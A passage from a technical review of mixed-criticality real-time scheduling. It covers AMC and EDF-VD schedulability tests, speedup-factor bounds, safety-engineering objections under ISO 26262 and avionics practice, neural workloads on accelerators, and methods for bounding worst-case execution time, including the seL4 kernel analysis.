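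Vestal instead used an algorithm by Neil Audsley that fills the priority order from the bottom. The engineer looks for a task that would still meet its deadline if every other task had a higher priority, and gives it the lowest place. The engineer repeats this with the remaining tasks. If no task can take the lowest free place, no order will pass the test. This works because a task's response time depends on which tasks have higher priority, but not on their order. For n tasks, the algorithm needs at most n(n+1)/2 tests. With 20 tasks, that is 210 tests, compared with more than two billion billion possible orders.

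Baruah and colleagues reduced the number of tests further for AMC, to 2n − 1 for n tasks, or 39 for 20 tasks. Among tasks of the same criticality, the one with the longest deadline is always the best candidate for the lowest unassigned priority, so each priority has at most two candidates. Burns and Davis describe a version that tries the LO candidate first, which keeps the HI tasks as high in the priority order as possible.

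In the neural example, the post-processing task is tested first at the lowest priority and fails with a response time of 10 ms. The control task passes at that priority with a response time of 16 ms, so it keeps it. The post-processing task then takes the highest priority, after three tests in all.

Vestal also measured the benefit of these methods by calculating how much all execution times could grow before a task missed its deadline. In the three avionics systems, the times could grow by 8%, 24% and 7% under the usual analysis, and by 20%, 26% and 9% under Vestal's. When Vestal also divided critical tasks with long periods into short slices, so that they ran as if they had shorter periods and got higher priorities, the times could grow by 20%, 76% and 70%. Vestal called these results suggestive but not conclusive, because Honeywell had not collected the data for this purpose and Vestal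 had to guess which estimate belonged to which level.

### Losing less LO work

AMC as published in 2011 often switches to HI mode unnecessarily. Suppose the control task in the example starts on an idle core and needs 9 ms. It reaches C(LO) at 6 ms, and the system enters HI mode. The scheduler then drops a post-processing job that arrives at 7 ms, although there was enough time to run both.

Bate and colleagues' version, AMC-RH, switches when a HI job is still unfinished a time R(LO) after the core became busy with work of that priority or higher, rather than when the job has executed for C(LO). For the control task, R(LO) is 10 ms. The post-processing job that arrives at 7 ms now runs immediately and finishes at 11 ms. At 10 ms the control job is still unfinished, so the system starts dropping new LO jobs, but none arrives before the control job finishes at 13 ms and the system returns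 to normal. Both jobs meet their deadlines.

The AMC-rtb test remains valid because the HI equation already allows LO jobs to start until R(LO). In simulations of 500 task sets with periods like those in cars and aircraft, AMC-RH dropped LO jobs or let them miss their deadlines 2.5% as often as the original AMC, and spent 1.7% as much time dropping LO work. AMC-RH can fail on some task sets that the original could schedule, but engineers have no practical test to identify these sets, so the loss is mostly theoretical.

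### Earliest deadlines and virtual deadlines

Another family of schedulers uses earliest deadline first (EDF), which has no fixed priorities and always runs the ready job whose deadline is nearest. When every task has only one execution-time estimate, EDF is the best possible scheduler for a single core. A task's utilisation is its execution time divided by its period, or the share of the core it needs. If deadlines equal periods, EDF meets every deadline whenever the tasks' total utilisation is at most 100%. With two criticality levels, EDF is no longer the best, and Burns and Davis note that it cannot schedule some task sets that another scheduler could.

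EDF fails on these task sets because it may leave a HI job with a distant deadline until late. If the job then overruns C(LO), too little time remains to finish it. Baruah, Bonifaci and colleagues analysed a remedy called EDF-VD ("earliest deadline first with virtual deadlines") in *The preemptive uniprocessor scheduling of mixed-criticality implicit-deadline sporadic task systems* (2012). In LO mode, the scheduler gives each HI job a virtual deadline earlier than its real one, so the job runs sooner and any overrun shows up sooner. If a job overruns, the scheduler drops all LO jobs and goes back to the real deadlines for the HI tasks.

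Every virtual deadline is the real one multiplied by the same factor x, which lies between 0 and 1. The engineer calculates x from three utilisations:

- a is the total utilisation of the LO tasks.
- b is the total utilisation of the HI tasks, using C(LO).
- c is the total utilisation of the HI tasks, using C(HI).

The factor is x = b / (1 − a), and the system passes the test if x × a + c ≤ 1.

The formula for x ensures that deadlines are met in LO mode. Shortening the HI tasks' deadlines by the factor x in effect raises their utilisation from b to b/x. EDF meets all deadlines as long as a + b/x is at most 1, and b / (1 − a) is the smallest x that satisfies this condition. The test covers HI mode. In LO mode, a LO job can run ahead of a HI job only if its deadline comes before the HI job's virtual deadline. LO tasks can therefore delay the HI job only during the first fraction x of the time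 between its release and its real deadline, so the test counts their share of the core as x × a instead of a.

Suppose the LO tasks need 0.5 of the core, and the HI tasks need 0.2 normally and 0.7 in the worst case. Reserving worst-case time for every task would take 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 cores. With EDF-VD, x is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the test gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the system passes on one core.

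Two tasks with these utilisations show how the virtual deadline helps. The LO task needs 9 ms every 18 ms. The HI task runs every 20 ms and needs 4 ms normally or 14 ms at worst. Both start at time 0.

Ordinary EDF runs the LO task first, because its deadline is 18 ms and the HI task's is 20 ms. The HI task starts at 9 ms and reaches its C(LO) at 13 ms. Even if the system drops all LO work at that point, the HI task needs another 10 ms and finishes at 23 ms, 3 ms late. Under EDF-VD, the HI task has a virtual deadline of 0.4 × 20 = 8 ms, so it runs first. It overruns its C(LO) at 4 ms and finishes at 14 ms. If it doesn't overrun, it finishes at 4 ms and the LO task finishes at 13 ms, so both meet their deadlines.

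In this example, the HI tasks' worst-case utilisation could rise to 0.8 before the test failed. At 0.7, any x between 0.4 and 0.6 would work. Baruah and colleagues suggest a value near the middle of such a range because it leaves some tolerance for jobs that arrive slightly off schedule. They also proved that EDF-VD can schedule every system that worst-case reservation can schedule.

### Limits on any scheduler

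None of these tests is exact. They never accept a system that could miss a guaranteed deadline, but they sometimes reject one that would have worked. This is to be expected because deciding whether a two-level system is schedulable is NP-hard in the strong sense, as Baruah showed in 2009, even for jobs that run once and all arrive at the same moment. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer the question for every system in a time that stays manageable as the number of jobs grows.

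Researchers evaluate a scheduler by comparing it with a hypothetical clairvoyant scheduler that receives advance notice of whether any job will exceed its C(LO). The speedup factor is how much faster the processor must be for the real scheduler to handle every system that the clairvoyant one can. A factor of 1 means the real scheduler is as good as the clairvoyant one.

| Scheduler | Speedup factor | Workload |
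|---|---|---|
| EDF-VD | 4/3 | Repeating tasks with D = T |
| Fixed priority for each job, set by Audsley's method | about 1.62 | A finite set of jobs |
| Worst-case time reserved for every job | 2 | A finite set of jobs |
| All HI jobs ranked above all LO jobs | No finite factor | A finite set of jobs |

The proof for EDF-VD uses m, the larger of the system's two total loads, which are a + b in LO mode and c in HI mode. Substituting m into the EDF-VD conditions shows that the system passes whenever a² − a + (1 − m) is at least 0. If m is 3/4, this expression equals (a − ½)², which is never negative, so any system passes if its load is at most 75% in each mode. Even a clairvoyant scheduler cannot handle a load above 100%, and a processor 4/3 as fast reduces a 100% load to 75%.

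No scheduler without foreknowledge can achieve a speedup factor below 4/3 for such tasks. Baruah and colleagues prove this with two tasks that start together. The LO task needs slightly more than 1 unit every 2 units. The HI task runs every 4 units and needs either 3 units or slightly more than 1. If the scheduler runs the LO task first and the HI task needs 3 units, the HI task finishes just after its deadline at 4. If the scheduler runs the HI task first and it needs only slightly more than 1 unit, the LO task finishes just after its deadline at 2. A clairvoyant scheduler would know which case it faced and succeed in both. The load is at most slightly above 75% in either case.

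*MC Fluid Simplified and Optimally Quantified* (Baruah, Easwaran and Guo, 2015) proved that 4/3 is also the best possible speedup factor for two-level systems on several processors, using a scheduler that gives each task a continuous share of processor time. *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees* (Liu, Spasic and colleagues, 2016) let LO tasks keep a reduced budget in HI mode and found a speedup factor that depends on the workload and reaches 4/3 in the worst case.

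### Why ranking by criticality fails

Ranking every HI task above every LO task is simple and protects HI tasks from LO overruns without any timer. Baruah and colleagues proved that this is the best possible method when all jobs have the same deadline. However, it ignores urgency, so a HI task with a distant deadline can delay a LO task with a near one. Burns and Davis report that the method has no finite speedup factor.

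Suppose a HI job needs 100 ms and has a deadline of 1 second, while a LO network driver needs 0.1 ms and has a deadline of 1 ms. If the driver runs first, both jobs easily meet their deadlines on an ordinary processor. If the HI job runs first, the driver finishes after 100.1 ms and would need a processor about 100 times as fast to meet its deadline. If the HI job instead needs 1 second and has a deadline of 10 seconds, the processor would have to be about 1,000 times as fast. The HI job can be made longer still, so no fixed speedup is enough for every case.

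When a scheduler ranks tasks by criticality, lowering a task's criticality can also make it miss its deadline. Guo and colleagues describe a HI task that needs 20 time units and has a deadline of 40. If its engineers decide it is less critical and relabel it LO, it has to wait for another HI task that takes 28 units, and finishes at 48. A company might then have to certify a task to a higher level than it needs, just to keep it on time. Guo and colleagues proved that AMC and EDF-VD avoid this problem, so a system that passes either algorithm's schedulability test still passes after a task's criticality is lowered.

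### From theory to real systems

Bate and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the avionics industry was adopting AMC for mixed-criticality systems. However, *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) found no mode switch like AMC's in the source code of ten scheduling policies from four hypervisors (Bao, Xen, ACRN and Xvisor). None of the ten lets an engineer label a program with a criticality level either, so engineers who use these hypervisors have to express criticality through partitions, budgets, caps or priorities. The survey left out closed-source products, some of which may have a mode switch.

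AMC and EDF-VD also need a processor that can interrupt a job at any moment, and many neural accelerators can't do that. *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-mode model to an accelerator on AMD's Versal chips. The accelerator is a grid of small processors called tiles, and a tile must finish any job it starts. In the paper's smallest design, one tile runs only HI tasks, another runs only LO tasks, and a third is shared. A program on a separate tile assigns the jobs. It normally sends LO jobs to the shared tile, but if a HI job is waiting while the HI tile is busy, it stops sending LO jobs there and gives the HI job that tile.

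The shared tile may have just begun a low-criticality (LO) job when a high-criticality (HI) job needs it, so the program has to reserve the tile early. The safety margin includes the LO job's worst-case execution time, plus the time to detect that the tile is free, copy the data and start the HI job. With a driving workload, the design cut the accelerator's idle time by 65.5% and doubled the number of LO jobs completed, compared with a design that gave each level its own hardware. Execution time increased by less than 0.8%.

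But the HI guarantee now depends on how long a LO job can run. On these tiles, an error in the LO estimate can delay a HI task, whereas on an ordinary core the system can prevent this by stopping the LO job at the end of its budget. If the LO job is a neural network, engineers need a bound on its run time that is as trustworthy as the bounds for the HI tasks, even if nothing safety-related uses its output.

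## Whether the scheduling model matches real safety engineering

Mixed-criticality schedulers protect HI tasks by dropping LO tasks when a HI task runs too long. Safety engineers have objected to this since at least 2013, because lives can also depend on a task with a lower integrity level. *Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory* (Baruah and Burns, 2019) traces much of the criticism to how the schedulers treat LO tasks after an overrun. Other objections concern the model's vocabulary, its time estimates and the isolation it provides.

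### Three meanings of "criticality"

Vestal's 2007 model gives each task a single level, which stands for its integrity level, the harm a missed deadline would do, and the confidence engineers need in its execution-time estimate. Graydon and Bate (2013), in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, object that these properties can differ for the same task. For example, a function might have a high integrity level and need rigorous development because a wrong value would cause harm, even though finishing late would cause none.

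Ekberg and Yi later gave "criticality" another meaning by using "criticality modes" for the configurations a system adopts after a hardware failure. Graydon and Bate give the example of a combat drone entering a dogfight, where vision and control become more important than in normal flight and de-icing becomes less important, but confidence in the time estimates does not change. They propose "importance" for the consequence of a missed deadline, "confidence" for trust in a time estimate, and "scheduler mode" for what the AMC papers call LO and HI mode.

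Researchers have taken up part of this advice. Jiang (2019) reports in *How to Build a Mixed-Criticality System in Industry?* that newer papers use "system mode" where older ones used "system criticality level". Burns and Davis list seven groups of researchers who have examined the different meanings, including Paulitsch and colleagues, and Wilhelm (2018) in *Mixed Feelings About Mixed Criticality*.

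Bletsas, Awan and colleagues (2018) reply in *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* that the loose wording does not invalidate any existing analysis. They are right about the mathematics, because the AMC equations give the same response times whatever the labels mean. But an engineer using the equations must decide which tasks to label LO, and the loose wording can lead them to copy the labels from the integrity levels.

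### Why a lower ASIL does not make a task expendable

Esper and colleagues show why copying the integrity levels into the scheduling model is a mistake for cars. ISO 26262 derives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three ratings of a hazardous event. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E1 to E4) is how likely the dangerous situation is, and controllability (C1 to C3) is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C, 10 is D, and any lower total is QM (quality management).

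| Comparison | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esper and colleagues, first task | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |
| Esper and colleagues, second task | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Jiang, first task | S3 | E2 | C2 | A |
| Jiang, second task | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |

Esper and colleagues compare two failures that are equally severe and equally hard to control. One gets the lowest ASIL and the other the highest only because the first involves a much rarer situation. In Jiang's comparison, dropping the ASIL A task would be much more dangerous than dropping the ASIL B task.

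Overruns may not be random, so the scheduler may drop a task just when the car needs it. A crowded junction, for example, could make a HI planning task run long and also create the rare situation in which the dropped task is needed. If overruns did happen at random moments, the car would seldom be in that situation when the scheduler dropped the task, and a defender of the model could argue that this rarity should count.

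Severity alone does not reliably show which tasks can be dropped, because a function's worst failure may be to act when it should not. An airbag that fires on an open road is dangerous. Dropping the airbag task would prevent that failure, but the airbag would then not fire in a crash. Engineers therefore have to consider what would happen if each task stopped.

Jiang proposes two steps for deciding which tasks to keep. Engineers first analyse the effects of terminating each task and keep every task whose loss could be catastrophic. They then keep every task that those tasks depend on. In a car with automatic braking, the first step would keep the braking task, and the second would keep the perception task that supplies its obstacle list, even if the perception task had a lower ASIL. The same analysis must also identify redundant channels that ISO 26262 decomposition has given lower ASILs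 than the function they jointly perform.

Bletsas and colleagues change the model to allow such choices. Besides a criticality, which sets how conservative its time estimate must be, each task gets an importance, which determines whether it keeps running in HI mode. The designer can also add fallback tasks that start only at the mode switch. The AMC-rtb test hardly changes, except that the engineer sorts the higher-priority tasks in the HI equation by importance instead of criticality.

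This corrects the labels but doesn't provide the processor time that the extra tasks need, so it doesn't resolve the criticism as fully as Bletsas and colleagues believe. Mixed-criticality scheduling saves no processor time when every task on a core is important. In the earlier example, AMC could fit the control and post-processing tasks on one core only because it dropped the post-processing task after an overrun. If the engineer marks that task as important, the system fails the test.

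### Several estimates for the same code

Bletsas and colleagues report that critics, including Ernst and Di Natale (2016), point out that no safety standard provides for several worst-case execution times for one task. Esper and colleagues found that the standards call for more rigorous tests at higher integrity levels but do not tie particular estimation techniques to particular levels. They add that more rigorous testing could even produce a less pessimistic estimate.

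Bletsas and colleagues reply that C(LO) is a threshold for switching modes and that researchers call it a WCET only out of habit. The designer can choose it freely, because only C(HI) has to be a proven upper bound. They also cite Baruah's 2018 argument that the standards may not mention multiple estimates but give no technical reason against them. Baruah wrote that the objections "seem in large part to be a social and cultural problem".

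Graydon and Bate also question Vestal's assumption that a larger estimate deserves more confidence. One analysis tool might produce a larger number than another but have weaker evidence that it works correctly. They consider this a minor problem for the scheduler, because when the more trustworthy method gives the smaller number, an engineer can use that number for both C(LO) and C(HI). The assumption almost certainly holds when C(LO) is the longest time seen in tests and C(HI) comes from sound static analysis, which examines every path through the code.

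The threshold argument answers the objection for HI tasks, whose guarantee depends on C(HI). It is incomplete for LO tasks, because they meet their deadlines only while the HI tasks stay within C(LO).

### What the scheduler promises LO tasks

Baruah and Burns defend the original model by separating verification from survivability. Verification shows before deployment that the system will behave correctly if certain assumptions hold, and survivability is how well it copes when they fail. Engineers verify the LO tasks on the assumption that no job exceeds its C(LO), in which case the scheduler never switches modes. Dropping LO tasks after a switch therefore has no effect on the proof for those tasks, and may never happen in operation.

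Agrawal, Baruah and Burns argue in *Semi-Clairvoyance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) that extreme run times are very unlikely. On modern processors, a task's true worst-case execution time (WCET) can be several orders of magnitude longer than almost all of its runs, and the task reaches it only under a "perfect storm" of conditions.

This defence works if the evidence for C(LO) is as strong as the LO tasks require. When the only LO task is a music player, ordinary measurements of the HI task are enough. If a LO task provides an ASIL B warning, the warning is on time only if the HI task stays within C(LO), so the engineer needs evidence for C(LO) that would satisfy an ASIL B assessment. In a two-level system, the same C(LO) protects all the LO tasks, so the most demanding one determines how much evidence is needed. If the estimate is wrong, all the LO tasks can stop at once, including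 tasks meant to back each other up.

Baruah and Burns call the original schedulers "emphatically not survivable" for LO tasks, because even the smallest overrun removes the whole LO workload.

### Reducing LO service instead of ending it

To improve on this, Baruah and Burns define two measures. Robustness is the multiple of its C(LO) that a HI job can run for before the LO tasks lose any service. Resilience is the fraction of normal service the LO tasks keep once the job runs past that point.

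Baruah and Burns give an example with one HI task that has a period of 30 ms and needs 3 ms of processor time normally and 18 ms at worst. The paper doesn't specify a time unit, so milliseconds are an assumption here. Two LO tasks together need half of the core. The scheduler gives each task a continuous share of the processor. The standard version starts the HI task with 20% of the core, leaves 30% unused, and drops both LO tasks when the HI job has run for 3 ms. Baruah and Burns instead give the unused 30% to the HI task from the start, so it has half of the core and progresses faster. The designer can then choose when to reduce the LO tasks' service, and by how much.

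| HI running time when LO service falls | Time since release | Share of the core the HI task then needs | LO service that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 6 ms | 5/8 | 75% |
| 6 ms | 12 ms | 2/3 | 67% |
| 9 ms | 18 ms | 3/4 | 50% |
| 12 ms | 24 ms | all of it | none |

In every row, the HI job receives its full 18 ms by the deadline, so dropping everything at 3 ms was unnecessary here. A system with less spare time would have fewer options. If ρ is the robustness, the resilience in this example is (4 − ρ) / (5 − ρ). The 9 ms row has a robustness of 3 and a resilience of 1/2. Real processors can only approximate continuous shares by switching between tasks often. Baruah and Burns left AMC and EDF-VD for future work.

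A reduced budget also works in the fixed-priority example with the control and post-processing tasks, if the system switches to a 2 ms version of the post-processing task in HI mode. As before, the control task overruns its C(LO) at 10 ms. The short version then runs until 12 ms, and the control task finishes at its 18 ms deadline with no time to spare. The system keeps producing object lists, but the developer has to supply a version that is still useful with half the usual processing.

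Agrawal and colleagues study systems in which each job signals on arrival whether it will stay within its C(LO). If it won't, the scheduler can switch modes at once instead of waiting for the job to use up its C(LO). For repeating tasks whose deadlines equal their periods, this information reduces the best possible speedup factor from 4/3 to 1, so the scheduler does as well as one that has complete information in advance. A planning task whose run time depends on the number of nearby vehicles, for example, could count them before it starts. The count would have to predict run time reliably, since a wrong prediction could make the HI task miss its deadline.

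### Stopping and restarting tasks

Researchers often justify the mode switch as graceful degradation, a technique in IEC 61508 that keeps the more important functions running when resources are short. The standard's example is a system that stops logging errors so that it can keep its control function. Esper and colleagues point out that the functions in this example are ranked by priority, not criticality, and that the example assumes a hardware failure. They think a certification authority would probably reject a design that suspends one safety function to help another, and they recommend suspending only non-critical tasks. According to Jiang, Ernst and Di Natale similarly argue that terminating a task of any criticality could have catastrophic consequences.

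In *System Mode Changes*, Burns (2014) defends part of the comparison and concludes that the switch from LO to HI mode most resembles graceful degradation after a partial failure, while the return to LO mode is more like an exceptional change of function.

Graydon and Bate argue for keeping the scheduler's mode switch separate from the mechanism that handles hardware failures. The scheduler has to react to an overrun within one period, but moving a task to another computer after a failure can take many periods because the new computer first has to load the program and its data. Combining the two would also require more testing, since 2 scheduler modes and 4 hardware configurations could produce 8 combined modes, and engineers would have to test the transitions between them.

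Graydon and Bate also object to models in which dropped tasks never restart. Ekberg and Yi, for example, left the return to a lower mode for future work. Developers told Graydon and Bate in confidence that some functions with a high integrity level use input from functions with a low one. They justify this by designing the higher-level function to tolerate bad or missing input until a health monitor restarts the lower-level one. To do that, they need to know how long the input may be missing. AMC restarts LO tasks when the core becomes idle, which answers the basic objection, but the AMC-rtb test calculates only response times, so an engineer who needs a limit on how long the input is missing has to calculate it separately.

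Stopping a task is also harder than it is in the model. Jiang notes that a dropped LO task may already have sent requests to input or output devices. The processor can discard its own unfinished instructions, but requests in a device's buffer stay there and can block requests from HI tasks. Jiang concludes that the hardware needs a way to remove the dropped task's requests.

Shared software services cause a similar problem. If a LO task runs out of time while using a service that a HI task also needs, stopping it immediately could leave the service locked or its data half-changed. Heiser describes how seL4 reports such a timeout to another program, which can grant a small emergency budget or cancel the operation and restore the service's earlier state. The emergency budget takes time from other tasks, so the engineer has to include it in the response-time calculation. Heiser would prefer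 to prevent these timeouts.

### Whether LO tasks can delay HI tasks

Esper and colleagues' most serious objection is that the model does not isolate HI tasks from LO tasks in time. A HI task's response time depends on how the system schedules LO tasks, so they expect it to be very difficult to convince a safety authority that HI and LO tasks are independent. The HI equation of AMC-rtb supports this objection because it includes the time that LO tasks can use before the mode switch. In the earlier example, a slightly larger post-processing budget made the control task fail the test.

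Bletsas and colleagues reply that certification authorities do not insist on zero interference. They cite CAST-32A, a forerunner of the current multi-core guidance for aircraft, which calls for applicants to identify and mitigate interference. In May 2026, Heiser took the stricter position that the system must prevent any interference.

These positions differ less than they seem to. The HI equation depends on the LO task's budget and period but not on what its code does. If an operating system developed to the HI level enforces both numbers, the developer can replace the LO program without changing the HI task's guarantee. An assessor could reasonably accept this as controlled interference.

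Enforcing each job's budget is not enough, however. Suppose a fault makes the camera deliver images every 5 ms instead of every 10 ms. Each post-processing job still stays within its 4 ms budget, but the control task now gets only 1 ms in every 5. By its deadline at 18 ms, it has run for 3 ms. It has not reached its C(LO) of 6 ms either, so AMC has not switched to HI mode, and the control task misses its deadline in what the scheduler treats as normal operation.

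Burns and Davis state that a mixed-criticality system must stop jobs that run too long and prevent tasks from releasing jobs too close together. Bletsas and colleagues suggest that an early release could trigger a mode switch, but say the problem needs further study. A budget like those seL4 enforces would also solve the problem in this example, because it would limit the post-processing task to 4 ms in each 10 ms period however many images arrived.

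With both limits in place, the objection is much weaker for processor time on a single core. It still applies to shared memory and devices, which neither limit covers.

### Fixed partitions in certified systems

Certified aircraft systems usually avoid the dispute by dividing the processor's time in advance. Under ARINC 653, partitions run in a fixed cycle, and tasks within each partition run by fixed priority. The scheduler cannot give one partition's unused time to another, and mixed-criticality scheduling gets its advantage from reusing that time. Burns and Davis reserve the name "mixed-criticality" for systems that trade some isolation for sharing, and call systems that aim only for complete isolation "multiple-criticality".

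The control and post-processing tasks do not fit on one core when both have worst-case time reserved, so the engineer has to buy a faster processor, use a second core or run the post-processing less often. In return, the safety argument for the control task is much simpler. An engineer could also run AMC inside one partition, but it could then share time only among the tasks in that partition.

Graydon and Bate suggest presenting mixed-criticality scheduling as a way to demonstrate partitioning while using less conservative time estimates for functions that can tolerate more uncertainty. They also recommend writing a full safety argument for the revised model and inviting criticism of it, because the relationship between scheduling, timing evidence and risk is too complex to judge informally.

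Bletsas and colleagues hope to influence future standards. They point out that fixed-priority scheduling also took many years and a great deal of work to gain endorsement in the standards.

In February 2026, Burns and Davis published the fourteenth and final edition of their review, with a new section on work from 2022 to the end of 2025. Davis's work has moved towards neural components. The University of York lists several papers by Davis on adaptive mixed criticality in 2022, then papers on scheduling classifiers in 2023 and 2024, including one on real-time hazard perception.

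### Neural components as LO tasks

Most of these objections have little force when the suspended task is a cabin assistant that only talks to passengers. Losing it harms nobody, so it meets Esper and colleagues' condition that only non-critical tasks be suspended. The system must still enforce the assistant's budget and release rate, and deal with any work the assistant has already sent to a device or accelerator.

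A perception network that supplies the braking function is a much worse candidate for being stopped. Its developers may have given it a low ASIL, or none, because a separate monitor checks its output. If the engineer copies that level into the scheduler, an overrun in another task can stop the network just when traffic is heavy.

Bletsas and colleagues' model could let the engineer give the perception task low criticality and high importance, and they suggest using the same time estimate for such a task in both modes. The system cuts off any job that exceeds the estimate but starts the next one as usual. This works well if long runs are rare and isolated. Those of neural post-processing may not be, because its run time can depend on the number of objects in the image, and consecutive images of a crowded junction contain similar numbers of objects. If one job exceeds the estimate, the next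 few probably will too, and the braking function might not receive a new object list until the junction clears. To rule this out, the engineer needs an estimate that covers the most crowded scene the car will meet.

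## Bounding execution time for ordinary code and neural inference

A scheduling test is only as reliable as the execution-time estimates it uses. Engineers can calculate them from the program's code without running it, time the program on the real chip, or fit a probability distribution to the measured times. Neural inference makes all three methods harder to apply, even though a network's arithmetic is more regular than most ordinary code.

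### Static analysis

Static analysis calculates an upper bound on a program's worst-case execution time (WCET) from its binary code and a model of the processor. Altmeyer, Lisper and colleagues (2015), in *WCET and Mixed-Criticality*, describe how it works and where it can go wrong. The main steps are:

1. A tool extracts the control-flow graph. This divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish, and records which block can follow which.
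2. The tool or the engineer finds a bound for each loop, the most times it can repeat.
3. A hardware model gives the longest time each block can take. The model has to track what may be in the cache, because an instruction that has to fetch data from main memory can take 100 times as long as one that finds it in the cache.
4. A solver finds the path with the largest total time. It treats the problem as an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and limits whose solutions are whole numbers.

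Suppose a function goes through a list of up to 50 detected objects and calculates the distance to each one in the car's lane.

| Block | Longest time (cycles) | Runs on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| A: start | 20 | 1 |
| B: check whether any objects remain | 5 | 51 |
| C: object in lane, calculate distance | 80 | 50 |
| D: object elsewhere, skip it | 30 | 0 |
| E: return the result | 10 | 1 |

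The solver maximizes 20a + 5b + 80c + 30d + 10e, where a to e are the numbers of times blocks A to E run. The equations a = 1, b = a + c + d and b = c + d + e come from the graph, since the program must enter block B as often as it leaves it. The loop bound adds c + d ≤ 50. The maximum is 4,285 cycles.

This bound may be too pessimistic. If the code stops calculating distances after ten objects, no real run can follow the path in the table. Adding the constraint c ≤ 10 lowers the bound to 2,285 cycles. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on the seL4 kernel, explains that tools generally cannot work out such restrictions, or the bounds of variable-length loops, from the binary alone.

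The result is a true upper bound if the loop bounds, the hardware model and the tool are all correct. Altmeyer and colleagues give an example of a tool that fails because it treats integers as unbounded. A loop starts with a counter at 254, adds 2 on each iteration, and continues while the counter is at most 255. The tool calculates that the loop runs once, but an 8-bit counter wraps from 254 to 0, so the real loop never ends.

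The hardware model is harder to check. Processor manuals often omit timing details or get them wrong, and manufacturers rarely release the full design. A tool also cannot just assume the slowest outcome for each instruction, because on some processors a cache hit can change the order of later work and make the whole program slower. This effect is called a timing anomaly. Altmeyer and colleagues still think static analysis can justify more confidence than measurement, because engineers can verify its models and algorithms and do not depend on having chosen the right tests.

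### The seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel needs a WCET bound as much as the tasks do. If a control task becomes ready while the kernel is serving another program, the task may have to wait for the kernel to finish. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit et al., 2026) describes how seL4 gained such a bound and lost it.

In 2011, Blackham and colleagues completed the first sound worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis of a whole kernel with memory protection, using seL4 on a 32-bit Arm processor. Sewell and colleagues later proved the loop bounds on the C source code and carried them over to the binary. Then Arm introduced processors that execute instructions out of order, and stopped publishing instruction latencies (the number of cycles an instruction can take) even for its simpler processors. The analysis tool was also no longer maintained, and seL4 became more complex.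 The kernel lost its hard real-time guarantees, but the proof that its code is correct does not depend on latencies.

Arm has since resumed publishing latencies for its in-order processors, and Sillitoe and colleagues expect to analyse one of these processors. They work mainly on RISC-V, an open processor architecture with open-source designs. They adapted the analysis tool Heptane, which can now process the complete 64-bit kernel.

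The kernel has about 13,000 instructions and 50 loops. A function's execution time can depend on where the program called it from, so the analysis distinguishes about 110,000 calling contexts. The integer linear program has 3.1 million variables and 5.9 million constraints, and a full analysis takes about three hours.

The current estimate for the longest kernel operation is 21 million cycles. At 1 GHz that would take 21 ms, longer than the period of a 20 ms control loop. But Sillitoe and colleagues consider this only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because they assumed ten iterations for every loop, used placeholder latencies, and have not yet excluded impossible paths. A designer may also be able to rule out the slowest operations. Trustworthy Systems notes that destroying kernel objects tends to take longest, and that some systems never need to do it after start-up.

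To replace the placeholders, the team simulates each part of the open-source CVA6 processor with random instructions and records the longest delay. A model checker then tries to prove that the part can never take longer. If it finds a counterexample, the team raises the limit or corrects the assumptions behind the test. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. A few loops will remain difficult because they go through lists whose length depends on how the designer configures the system.

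About 11,000 lines of code took this much effort, which suggests that static analysis is far from covering a GPU and its driver, whose designs are mostly closed.

### Measurement with a margin

The simpler method is to run the program many times, take the longest time measured and add a safety margin. The measurements use the real binary on the real chip, so an error in a hardware model cannot affect the result. However, Altmeyer and colleagues point out that engineers cannot test every input with every possible state of the processor. Even tests that follow every path through the code may miss the cache contents that make one of those paths slow.

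Some tools measure the execution time of each block of code separately, then combine the times as static analysis does. This can find a slow path that no test followed from end to end, but the estimate may still be too low if the tests missed a block's slowest time. It can also be too high if the slowest times of two blocks never occur in the same run.

A margin of a given size does not add a fixed amount of confidence, and Burns and Davis remark that it would be hard to say how much a 10% increase in every estimate would add. From the tests alone, after n independent runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a later run exceeding the longest time so far is below about 3/n, provided that conditions stay the same. For 50,000 runs, that limit is 6 in 100,000. A network that processes 30 images a second runs 108,000 times an hour, so even after 50,000 test runs, an average of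 up to about six runs an hour could take longer than the longest test run.

The timer can also be wrong. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, timed inference on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, with the software's clock and with an external instrument that monitored an output pin. In three runs with heavy writing to storage, the software log looked normal, with all 100 inferences recorded each time. The instrument should have recorded 200 changes on the pin per run, but it recorded 2, 122 and 0. Swami and Chougule could not find the cause, though a fault in the instrument's computer might explain the third run.

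### Probabilistic estimates

A probabilistic WCET (pWCET) replaces the single estimate with a curve that gives the probability of exceeding any chosen budget. In an example by Burns and Davis, a run exceeds a budget of 55 time units with probability 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 70 with probability 10⁻⁹.

These probabilities are per run, while safety targets are usually per hour. A task with a 20 ms period runs 180,000 times an hour, so the budget of 70 allows at most 180,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ overruns an hour on average, or about one every 5,600 hours. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day could have up to 180 overruns a day. With the budget of 55, a single car could have up to 1.8 overruns an hour. To keep overruns below 10⁻⁹ an hour, the probability per run would have to be below about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

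Nobody can test such small probabilities directly, since a billion runs of this task would take 231 days. Engineers instead use extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the longest measured times and extends it to times no test has reached. The extension is valid only if the tests represent operating conditions, and the result can depend on how many measurements count as "longest".

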